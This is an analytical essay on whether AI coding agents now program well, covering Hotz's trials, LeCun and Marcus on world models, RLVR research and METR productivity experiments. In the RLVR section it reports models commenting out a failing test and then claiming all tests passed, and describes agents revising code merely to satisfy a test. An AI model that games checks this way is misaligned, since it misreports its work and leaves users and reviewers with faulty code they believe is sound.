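Hotz's November trials are good evidence that some models now beat a very strong programmer at some kinds of programming. One good example is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, and Hotz is a convincing witness because he is an expert who had publicly said that this couldn't.

The November trials are weaker evidence about the polish he complained of in May. Most of the November jobs were small or could be scored automatically by hidden tests, running times or benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on work that can be scored this way. A faster kernel can be checked by timing it, but before anyone can check that firmware stays reliable when someone pulls out the cable at the wrong moment, somebody has to think of the ways it could go wrong and build a test for each.

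Several things besides the models changed between May and November, and any of them could explain part of the improvement. Hotz was doing different jobs, and he said he had become better at using agents. For the server, he also had one model managing others. Giving a November model one of the jobs from May would help separate these effects. The USB firmware would no longer be a fair test, because the finished code is public and a model may have trained on it, but a similar job on another undocumented chip would work.

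Other programmers might also get quite different results. Hotz has spent years on compilers and GPU code, so he can recognise a bad kernel that most people would accept. Someone with less experience could gain more, because the model is better than them at more things, or less, because they miss more of its mistakes. 凤凰网 notes that these were personal tests, not independent benchmarks.

The title of Hotz's post, "AI is Now Smarter than Me", refers to a few leading products, so a company that bought a weaker agent can't assume it would do as well. Hotz runs Kimi K3.1 on his own machines, and he expects to wait another year or two for a local model that is clearly smarter than he is.

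### What Hotz gave up

In November Hotz abandoned the idea that progress in LLMs was about to level off. New technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the method nears its limits. In the era of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, when he wrote the May post, Hotz had thought that mediocre training data was keeping LLMs near the top of their S-curve.

Hotz expects the labs to improve their training tasks, and he now points out that models have finally beaten the video game Pokémon Red. He also argues that models must have plenty of room to learn more efficiently, since a human brain learns from far less data. The brain shows that such learning is possible, but not that LLMs will achieve it. After the trials, though, Hotz had better reasons than this to think LLMs had not yet hit a ceiling. He doesn't mention world models or say whether he still agrees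 with LeCun and Marcus about them.

He also doesn't mention his forecast about organisations in the July or 30 November posts. *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026), published between them on 17 November, is about Anthropic and the danger of a world war. It describes a future, which he thinks may happen, where agents do business only with each other and no longer need people. This fear is odd given his claim that agents can't program, but it doesn't bear directly on whether companies are wasting money on agents in 2026.

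One remark Hotz made on 30 November fits poorly with his forecast. He writes that a massive amount of software is "extremely unoptimized" and that far better software could get much more out of existing hardware. If agents could safely make those improvements, large companies would gain a great deal. He had expected these companies to lose because of slow feedback and careless programmers, and neither problem arises when he tries out a model on his own code.

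## Does a statistical model of code have to fail?

Hotz's November trials count against his prediction that LLMs would never be able to program, but they don't show where his reasoning went wrong. The same reasoning led him to claim that better models make errors harder to see, which could be true even if the models program well.

### The imitation argument

In May Hotz called LLMs "sophisticated statistical models" whose job is to "mimic the distribution of programming", in phrases that The Decoder picked out. Spelled out, his argument runs like this:

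1. Training makes an LLM imitate the distribution of code that people have written, meaning which pieces of code tend to follow which.
2. A model that imitates this distribution learns what code looks like, but not what it does when it runs.
3. Nobody can program without predicting what code will do when it runs.
4. So an LLM cannot program.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The third premise is fairly safe, although an agent can work around part of it by running the code and reading the result. The first two are much more doubtful.

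Hotz also made a cruder version of the argument, which he dropped in November, that average data must produce an average model. This confuses a distribution with its average. Suppose programmers get a certain function right 30 per cent of the time, and a model imitates them perfectly. A single attempt by the model will also be right 30 per cent of the time. But if a harness runs the model ten times independently and keeps a result that passes a good test, the same model produces a correct function 97 per cent of the time.

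### What LeCun and Marcus say about code

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, now runs AMI Labs, which builds alternatives to LLMs. In a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system with such a model can plan by choosing a state to reach and searching for actions that lead there. LeCun says that a pure LLM does no such search.

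He has two other complaints. The first is that LLMs learn by predicting every detail of their input, which is hopeless for video because most of the details are unpredictable. Scientists avoid this problem by leaving details out, as when they predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The second is that experts can correct an LLM's answers to common questions, but there are always uncommon ones that nobody thought to include, and the LLM may answer those with nonsense.

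Only some of this applies to programming. LeCun accepts that predicting details is not much of a problem in language, because a model has a finite list of tokens to choose from. He also says that people can run programs and check proofs, so a system can rate its own output. In *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), an interview by an investor whose firm has a stake in AMI Labs, he says more bluntly that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, except in coding and maths, where manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". At a conference in the summer, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he again said that LLMs could write code but were useless for signals from real sensors.

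LeCun's view therefore gives little support to the claim that LLMs cannot program. It fits the AMD emulator, which consists mostly of symbols defined in a manual, better than the USB firmware, which depends on how a physical chip responds.

LeCun does give a reason to worry about agents. He told Gamble he couldn't understand how people could even think of building agents that don't predict what their actions will do. With code, an agent can often act first and check the result afterwards, because a failed test takes a few seconds and a programmer can restore the old file. But if a command would delete customers' orders from a live database, somebody or something has to foresee that before it runs.

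The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the imitation premise most compactly when he told the interviewer Hoffmann that LLMs approximate the function of how humans use language, and are extremely good at it. He makes the longer case in his June 2025 essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines a world model as a stable internal record of some set of things, which the system keeps up to date. Ordinary software is full of them. A video game stores where each character is and what the player is carrying, and a programmer can point to the place in memory. Nobody can do that with an LLM, and Marcus concludes that everything LLMs do is "through mimicry".

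Marcus's main example is chess. An LLM can play the opening by repeating common sequences, but by the middle of the game there are too many possible positions for that, and it starts making illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but one of his readers caught it making that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, a newer OpenAI model, to play illegally after as few as four moves.

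These games show that a model can state a rule correctly and still break it. They are weaker evidence about coding agents, because a harness can keep the board outside the model and reject any illegal move, much as a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. Marcus himself thinks this kind of help matters a great deal. In his April 2026 essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave Claude Code that title because it is "NOT a pure LLM". He wrote that its leaked source code had at its centre 3,167 lines of ordinary program logic with 486 branch points. He added that whenever a model calls code, conventional computing does an important part of the work. He doesn't compare the same model with and without this logic, so most of the advance could still come from the model.

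Weeks before Hotz attacked coding agents, Marcus called one of them a possible game-changer. In a comment on his newsletter, he also told a reader that it would be "intellectually dishonest" to deny that AI had any value for coders. He could still welcome Hotz's post, since a useful tool can produce plenty of slop. But Marcus's argument is about LLMs working alone, and Hotz was using agents.

### What reinforcement learning adds

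The first premise describes pretraining, but labs now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards a model for writing a program that passes an automatic check, even if the program is unlike any code people have written. The models Hotz tried in the spring had gone through a great deal of this training.

Someone defending the premise could reply that RLVR merely picks out outputs the imitating model could already produce. The main evidence is a 2025 paper by Yue, Chen and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It compared models before and after RLVR on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The models did better after RLVR when given one attempt, but the earlier versions caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter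 model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before RLVR than after it, given 128 attempts at each. Code followed the same pattern, including on a set of 279 competition-style problems.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. RLVR then raises its chance to 90 per cent on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. Its average first-attempt score rises from 5 to 54 per cent, but its score with 256 attempts falls from almost 100 per cent to 60.

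Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable within limits that pretraining has set. But they tested small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and left open whether much more RLVR would change the result. They also suggested that training over many steps of interaction with an environment, which is how coding agents work, might produce new abilities.

In a more recent experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at which words make the difference. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used a model with 4 billion parameters and 120 problems from a US maths competition. RLVR had raised the model's first-attempt score from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers had the original model write the solutions, but wherever its top-ranked next token differed from the RLVR version's, they used the RLVR version's token. This changed only about 4 per cent of the tokens but raised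 the score to 18.4 per cent, recovering nine-tenths of the gain. Just making the original model start with the word "Alright" recovered about a third.

On this evidence, the original model could already write nearly all of a good solution and lacked only a few decisions along the way. Its own most probable tokens did not supply those decisions. When Zhang and colleagues used them at the same places, the score reached only 14.7 per cent.

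Other researchers have found that RLVR does create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model first becomes reliable at simple steps and can then chain them into solutions it could not reach before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested this kind of learning on families of coding problems, each built around a particular strategy. With suitable training, the models showed "grokking", a long period of little progress followed by a sudden jump to a method that works in general.

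The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. RLVR can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so it will almost never earn a reward. But it will complete a two-step exercise a quarter of the time and can learn from that. If practice on short exercises raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the 20-step task 36 per cent of the time. RLVR will then have only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model will be able to complete a task it almost never could before.

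Yue and colleagues' finding also supports Hotz less than it first seems to. If pretraining does set a limit, it is the best a model can do in hundreds of attempts, which is far above average. An employer cares mostly about the first attempt, which is what RLVR improves. There were also signs before May that models could go beyond known answers. In March, Willison (2026) quoted Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, on learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks.

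However, RLVR is only as good as its check. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that such methods work well where outcomes are clear, as in maths and coding, and struggle with open-ended tasks. Software involves both kinds of work, which fits Karpathy's suspicion that training does little to make code clean. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) points out that hand-made reward rules can be gamed. In May Hotz complained of models that commented out a failing test and then reported that every test had passed. Few programmers do this, so a good imitator would rarely do it either. The behaviour looks much more like the result of rewarding a model for passing tests, which makes it poor evidence for the imitation argument.

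### Can a language model follow a running program?

The second premise, that a model can imitate code without any grasp of what the code does, holds for spelling and layout but not for everything in the training text. Suppose a tutorial prints a line of code that multiplies 17 by 23, followed by its output, 391. To imitate this page well, a model has to work out what the code does. A model that has learned only that the answer has three digits might spread its probability evenly over all 900 such numbers, for a penalty of about 6.8 under the logarithmic rule used in pretraining, while a model that can multiply would get almost no penalty.

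Ordinary code contains few lessons of this kind. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes next-token prediction as a "sparse signal" for what programs mean, which is a milder form of Hotz's own point. Researchers have tried to fix this with execution traces, which are step-by-step records of a program as it runs. Here is one for a few lines that start with a $100 order and take off two discounts:

| Statement that runs | State afterwards |
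|---|---|
| total = 100 | total is 100 |
| discount = 10 | total is 100, discount is 10 |
| total = total − discount | total is 90, discount is 10 |
| discount = 20 | total is 90, discount is 20 |
| total = total − discount | total is 70, discount is 20 |
| return total | the program returns 70 |

A model that learns to predict the next row of such tables is learning a world model in LeCun's sense, where each program statement is an action. *Debugging code world models* (2026) defines the idea in the same terms. Predicting these rows is also much easier than predicting video, because a program's variables have exact values and there is no noise to ignore.

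The largest early test of this was Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter LLM from FAIR, the AI research laboratory at Meta, where LeCun then worked. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), its training traces came from more than 120 million Python functions, whole codebases and solutions to programming contests. *CWM* (2025) reports that, on validation functions with particular inputs, the model's predicted statements and states exactly matched the real ones more than 96 per cent of the time. It did less well when asked to predict the return value directly in the same format, so writing out the steps seems to matter.

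This training can also make a model better at writing software. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which adding execution traces and runnable environments to the training data improved results on later tasks. So an LLM can learn to predict what code does, and the second premise is false as a general rule. These results don't show how well the commercial models Hotz used had learned to do this.

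Whole systems also run for many more steps than short functions. If a model predicted each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would get a run of 100 steps entirely right about 90 per cent of the time and a run of 10,000 steps almost never. Traces also leave out some of the hardest errors. *CodeAlchemy* ran each program three times and discarded any whose traces were empty or differed between runs, which removed about three-quarters of the files. Such a filter tends to remove programs that depend on timing, and timing caused the error in the online shop that gave two discounts to the customer who double-clicked.

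Marcus also objects that finding useful correlations inside a model is not the same as finding a proper world model. In an older essay, *Muddles about Models*, he passes on an example from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Researchers had found that an LLM's internal numbers encoded the longitude of places, but on a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees. This works almost everywhere, but it puts neighbouring islands on either side of the 180th meridian at opposite ends of the line.

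That is a sensible worry about code, where faults often occur in unusual cases, but it is harder to use as proof that LLMs lack world models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander recalled that new versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models, remained. But new errors are weak evidence for that diagnosis if fixing the old ones doesn't count against it.

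### Does better imitation hide more errors?

Hotz's claim about hidden errors holds even if the imitation argument fails, provided that readers judge code by how it looks and models have learned to write code that looks good.

Suppose people write 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty. Careless people tend to write untidy code, so 6 of the faulty changes look untidy, compared with 9 of the 90 sound ones. An untidy change then has a 40 per cent chance of being faulty and a tidy one about 5 per cent, so it makes sense to read untidy code more closely. Now suppose an agent also makes 10 faulty changes in 100 but writes all 100 tidily. Its tidy changes are faulty 10 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people's, and tidiness no longer helps reviewers find the faults.

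LeCun supports Hotz on this point. He said in an April lecture that systems which manipulate language well "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

Whether users suffer depends on more than how easily reviewers spot a fault. The number of escaped defects is

E = N × d × (1 − r)

where N is the number of changes, d is the share that are defective, and r is the share of those that somebody catches before release. Hotz's claim is that r falls. The figures below are invented.

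| | Changes (N) | Defective (d) | Caught (r) | Escaped (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| Agents make as many errors per change | 300 | 10% | 60% | 12 |
| Agents make far fewer errors per change | 300 | 1% | 50% | 1.5 |

If agents are as error-prone as people, escaped defects rise sixfold. Harder detection, which is half of Hotz's story, doubles them because reviewers now miss 40 per cent of the faults instead of 20, and the extra volume triples them again. If agents make far fewer errors, fewer defects reach users than before anyone used agents, even though reviewers miss an even larger share. At this volume and catch rate, escaped defects break even at a defect rate of about 1.3 per cent. Knowing that faults are harder to detect is therefore not enough to tell whether harm rises. The number of escaped defects is not enough either, because one may misplace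 a button and another may charge every customer twice.

A falling r does not necessarily mean that reviewers are getting worse, either. RLVR should train away the errors that tests reveal and do little about the rest, so the errors left for reviewers would be mostly subtle. An expert like Hotz would then find errors harder and harder to detect even as the code improved.

### When weak programmers speed up

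In his forecast for large companies, Hotz adds that agents multiply the output of the people least able to notice a bad result. A hypothetical team has five strong programmers, who get 5 per cent of their changes wrong, and five weak ones, who get 20 per cent wrong. If each makes 10 changes a month, 12.5 per cent of the team's changes are wrong. If agents multiply only the weak programmers' output by ten, the team makes 550 changes a month, and about 103 of them, or 18.6 per cent, are wrong.

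The average rises only because of the assumption that the weak programmers alone speed up. However fast they become, the average cannot exceed their own 20 per cent, but the number of bad changes can keep growing without limit.

Some experienced users think skill matters more with agents than without them. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes and agrees with Willison's view that getting the most out of agents takes "extraordinary discipline and knowledge". This might mean strong programmers gain most, as Karpathy also expects. But Willison is talking about getting good results, and a weak programmer can submit ten times as many changes without any discipline. Willison and Hotz could both be right if strong programmers gain more useful work while weak ones gain more volume.

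The example also assumes that the weak programmers' error rate stays at 20 per cent when an agent writes their code. It could rise, because they now submit code they don't understand, or fall, because the agent is better than they are. At ten times the output, their rate would have to drop to about 13 per cent to bring the team's average back to where it was, and to 2 per cent to keep the number of bad changes the same.

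More changes also mean more to review. Suppose the team's reviewers can read only 100 changes a month and catch 80 per cent of the faults in those they read. Before agents, they read everything and missed 2.5 bad changes a month. With 550 changes, if they read 100 at random and merge the rest unread, about 88 bad changes get through. The company can prevent this by merging only changes that a person has read, but then 450 of them wait in the queue.

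## Experiments on whether agents save time

In the May post on his blog, *the singularity is nearer*, Hotz suspected that he could have done each of his agent-assisted jobs faster by hand. Nobody can check this for a single job, because a programmer who does it a second time already knows the solution. But an experimenter can collect many jobs and randomly decide for each whether the programmer may use AI. With enough jobs, the two groups will be about equally hard, so a large difference in average time probably comes from the AI. If programmers chose for themselves, they would use AI on the jobs that suit it, and the tools would look better than they are.

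### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. The tools it tested are long out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which the developers had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, at about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they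 mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. After the study, they still thought that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true slowdown could be very small. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the slowdown measured is more certain, because even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from a 20 per cent speedup. In a post about how it presented the result, METR (2025) also judged that this gap was more likely than the exact slowdown to hold in other settings.

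The developers were free to work without AI, and did so in about a sixth of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR checked. Anyone who could tell that AI would slow a task down could have done it by hand. If the slowdown is real, then, they kept choosing AI when it made them slower. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have been willing to work more slowly, but that doesn't explain why they thought they were faster.

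They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, though they misjudged how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, both with and without AI, where 1 would be a perfect match. Outside experts misjudged AI's effect even more, with 34 economists predicting time savings of 39 per cent and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38 per cent.

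Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and the developers' familiarity with the issues, since AI slowed them down more on the ones they knew best.

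That sounds a lot like Hotz's work on tinygrad, a codebase he knows extremely well, and less like his work on the undocumented USB chip. The trial also gave slight support to his complaint about polish. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on several of the same projects. It often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

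However, METR's trial is no basis for correcting Hotz's estimate of how agents affected his speed. If programmers always overrate AI's help, agents slowed him down even more than he thought. But METR's developers expected to be faster and felt faster, while Hotz was suspicious of prompting and felt slower. If people's expectations determine how fast they feel, agents may have sped him up without his noticing.

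The trial is also a poor guide to the agents he was using. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that Cursor's agent had limited abilities at the time, and that the developers worked with it interactively rather than leaving it to finish a task by itself. Becker and colleagues had warned that better models might speed up the same developers, and that AI might already help a great deal on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

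### Why METR distrusts its second experiment

METR started again in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they think the results are unreliable. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

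| Developers | Tools from | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| The 10 who returned | August 2025 onwards | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference or slowed developers down slightly. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding them up, and by more than the table suggests, because of which developers and tasks were missing from the experiment.

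By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part in experiments that required it. Those who refused probably gain the most from AI, or believe they do. Leaving them out makes the measured speedup too small.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who hates working without AI might do it for $150 but not for $50, so the cut probably drove away more of these developers and pushed the estimate in the same direction. METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

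The developers who stayed chose which tasks to submit, and between 30 and 50 per cent of them said they had held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will find no saving.

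The 64 per cent figure can also mislead. Without AI, the developer might never have done the two long tasks. In that case, AI made extra work possible rather than saving 36 hours, and that work may be worth much less than the time it would have taken by hand.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the slow ones, the remaining tasks make working by hand look faster than it is, which again makes the measured speedup from AI too small.

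The timing problem could make AI look either slower or faster than it was. Many developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several agents at once. Suppose a task needs 20 minutes of a developer's attention during an hour in which they also do other work. AI would look too slow if they reported the full hour, and too fast if they reported 15 minutes because they forgot the time they lost switching between jobs. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed, for instance in how many tests they wrote, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

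Most of these problems make any speedup look smaller, so METR is probably right that its estimate is too low. The size of the error is much harder to judge, because METR relied partly on conversations with developers, and its first trial had found that developers' impressions of their own speed were badly wrong. METR acknowledges that this problem applies to the very high speedups some developers report.

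*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent across the whole sample, 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. This is rough evidence that the missing tasks would probably have shown bigger savings than the ones METR measured. But nothing in the sample resembles the job that shrinks from 20 hours to 2, and the data can't show how common such jobs are.

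Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Researchers could also give everyone the same task.

### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

METR tried the same-task design in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which it published on 30 November 2026, the day Hotz wrote that the newest models had overtaken him. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing AI model.

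People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI model and the same job, which removed two of the main reasons for refusing to take part or holding tasks back.

But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't be used to answer Hotz's question from May. Its result would be 1.8 whether an expert working by hand would have needed six hours or 24 to reach the same outcome. If the expert would have needed six, Opus 4.6 was slowing people down and Fable 5 was speeding them up. If the expert would have needed 24, both models were saving a great deal of time.

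This fits the change in Hotz's own view, since Opus 4.6 was in use during his spring trials and Fable 5 came after them. But the job, like his GPU kernels and server in November, could be scored by timing the result, so the 1.8-fold gain may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

Yining Hua of Harvard found no such gain in a different comparison. A US export-control order cut off all customers from Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, leaving Opus 4.8 as the best model available in its family. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares how the share of pull requests merged changed before, during and after the suspension for developers who had used Fable 5 and for those who never had. According to an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within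 a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

Both results can be right, because a developer who does the same work in half the time may have the same share of it merged. Opus 4.8 was also a later model than the one in METR's pilot, and perhaps good enough for most of the tasks people gave it. Hua's comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and random assignment would have made that assumption much safer.

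### Trials in companies and laboratories

The largest randomised trials inside companies tested a simpler tool than an agent. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The companies randomly gave some of them an assistant that suggested code as they typed, and those developers completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was about 10 points, so the likely range is roughly 6 to 46 per cent. If they worked the same hours as before, each task took about 21 per cent less time.

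Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. This somewhat supports Hotz's assumption that AI increases the output of a company's weakest programmers most, although inexperienced programmers are not necessarily careless. The finding counts against Karpathy's expectation that the most skilled will gain most, but he was talking about directing agents, which may take more skill than accepting the assistant's suggestions.

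METR had chosen its own design partly because it distrusted measures like this. Becker and colleagues argue that a count of pull requests can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. They also criticize experiments that set an artificial task. One trial found that GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, made programmers 56 per cent faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server in JavaScript, and the model's training data probably included many of those.

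There is much less experimental evidence about agents, the kind of tool Hotz was attacking, than about autocomplete and chat. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) reviews the earlier research and concludes that all of it studied autocomplete or chat. This is slightly too strong, since the developers in METR's study had Cursor's agent.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared agents with copilots, which suggest code while the user stays in charge of each step. People completed 60 per cent of their tasks correctly with agents and 25 per cent with copilots. The standard errors were about 10 percentage points each, so the real difference could be a good deal smaller or larger. Correctly completed tasks took an average of 12.5 minutes of the user's time with agents and 25.1 minutes with copilots.

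That is a large saving, but it leaves out the time the agent spent working while the user did nothing and the time people spent on tasks they got wrong. If someone spent 40 minutes with an agent and ended up with a broken program, the 12.5-minute average would not include it. Hotz complained about jobs that were never quite finished, so an average over successes can't test his complaint. As in METR's later pilot, nobody in the comparison worked without AI.

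In *Echoes of AI* (2025), the median time to finish a programming task was 30.7 per cent shorter for participants who used AI assistants than for those who worked without AI. Some used assistants that were close to agents, but the figure covers all assistant users, so it is not an estimate for agents alone.

A newer experiment, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026), could help settle who benefits from AI. Its registered design first measures six parts of each participant's expertise, from coding knowledge to working memory, and then scores their work with and without AI. Two of its hypotheses are that AI helps people more the more expertise they have, and that it helps less when the requirements are given as an interview transcript, which is closer to how a customer describes a problem. The same models will also attempt every task without a human, so the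 design can separate what the person adds from what the model could have done alone.

The results so far are hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, November 2026), a review, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses about five. It concludes that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple conclusion that holds in every context. Autocomplete can help a beginner at a large company finish 26 per cent more tasks even if an expert using AI takes 19 per cent longer on a project they know well.

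### What the clock leaves out

Saving time on a task is useful only if the task was worth doing. In its survey of AI users in May 2026, METR (2026) therefore tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value to a worker, their team or its leaders. Someone who uses an agent to build five dashboards in a day may be working ten times as fast as they could by hand, but the company gains much less if nobody opens four of them. Output data suggest a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that a 180 per cent rise in saved code changes came with only a 30 per cent rise in software releases.

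Studies of time also stop the clock too early to catch escaped defects. METR's first trial did count the time that developers spent on corrections after a reviewer had looked at their work. It did not count what happened if users found an error a month later. Suppose an agent saves *s* hours on each task, but an extra share *p* of its tasks later need a repair that takes *c* hours. The average net saving per task is then

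*s* − *p* × *c*

If the agent saves half an hour per task and a repair takes ten hours, the gain disappears once an extra 5 per cent of tasks need repairs. If the agent makes fewer errors than a person would, the real saving is larger than the measured one. A serious outage can take so long to repair that even a very small increase in the chance of one cancels the gain from hundreds of tasks.

In a large company, the programmer who saves time by using an agent is often not the one who later fixes the agent's code. Programmers could therefore honestly report that agents make them faster while the company loses time overall. Hotz's warning about slow feedback could come true in this way even if every speed trial found a benefit.

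*Echoes of AI* also asked other developers to change the code from its experiment later, without AI. There was no significant difference in how long this took between code written with and without AI, but the times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Any added difficulty may also take longer to build up. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, development was faster only for the first two months, while the code stayed more complex for longer. An experiment with two-hour tasks would detect the early speedup but not the added complexity.

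## Tests of the code that agents write

The other half of Hotz's complaint is that agents produce a prototype quickly and then fail to finish the job. Trials of speed can't test this, so it has to be checked by examining the code. The result depends on whether "finished" means that the code passes the tests the agent ran, passes tests it never saw, satisfies the people who run the project, or is still easy to change a year later.

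### Why passing the tests is a weak standard

Most programs have far more cases than anyone can write tests for, as the double-clicking customer in the online shop showed. Tests also don't check how the code is arranged, so a program with three pasted copies of the discount check passes the same tests as a program with one.

Letting the agent run the tests while it works makes a pass less informative. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 40 are faulty, and the tests detect 30 of those. If the developers discarded the 30, 70 changes would remain and 10 of them (14 per cent) would be faulty. Suppose the agent instead revises the 30 until they pass, but only 20 of the revisions fix the fault and the other 10 just handle the case in the test. The agent has usefully fixed 20 changes, but all 100 now pass and 20 of them are faulty, twice as many as if the 30 had been discarded.

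### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents. It uses real problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub and includes manually written test cases (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, *UTBoost*, 2025). An agent's score is the share of problems for which its fix passes the tests.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years ago, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

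METR used that 68 per cent as the top of its scale, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent. On this scale the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points, but part of that came from strictness that maintainers also apply to human code.

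The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a change: it was badly written or ignored the project's standards, it broke other code, or it failed to solve the problem. How often they gave each reason varied by model. They found many more acceptable fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

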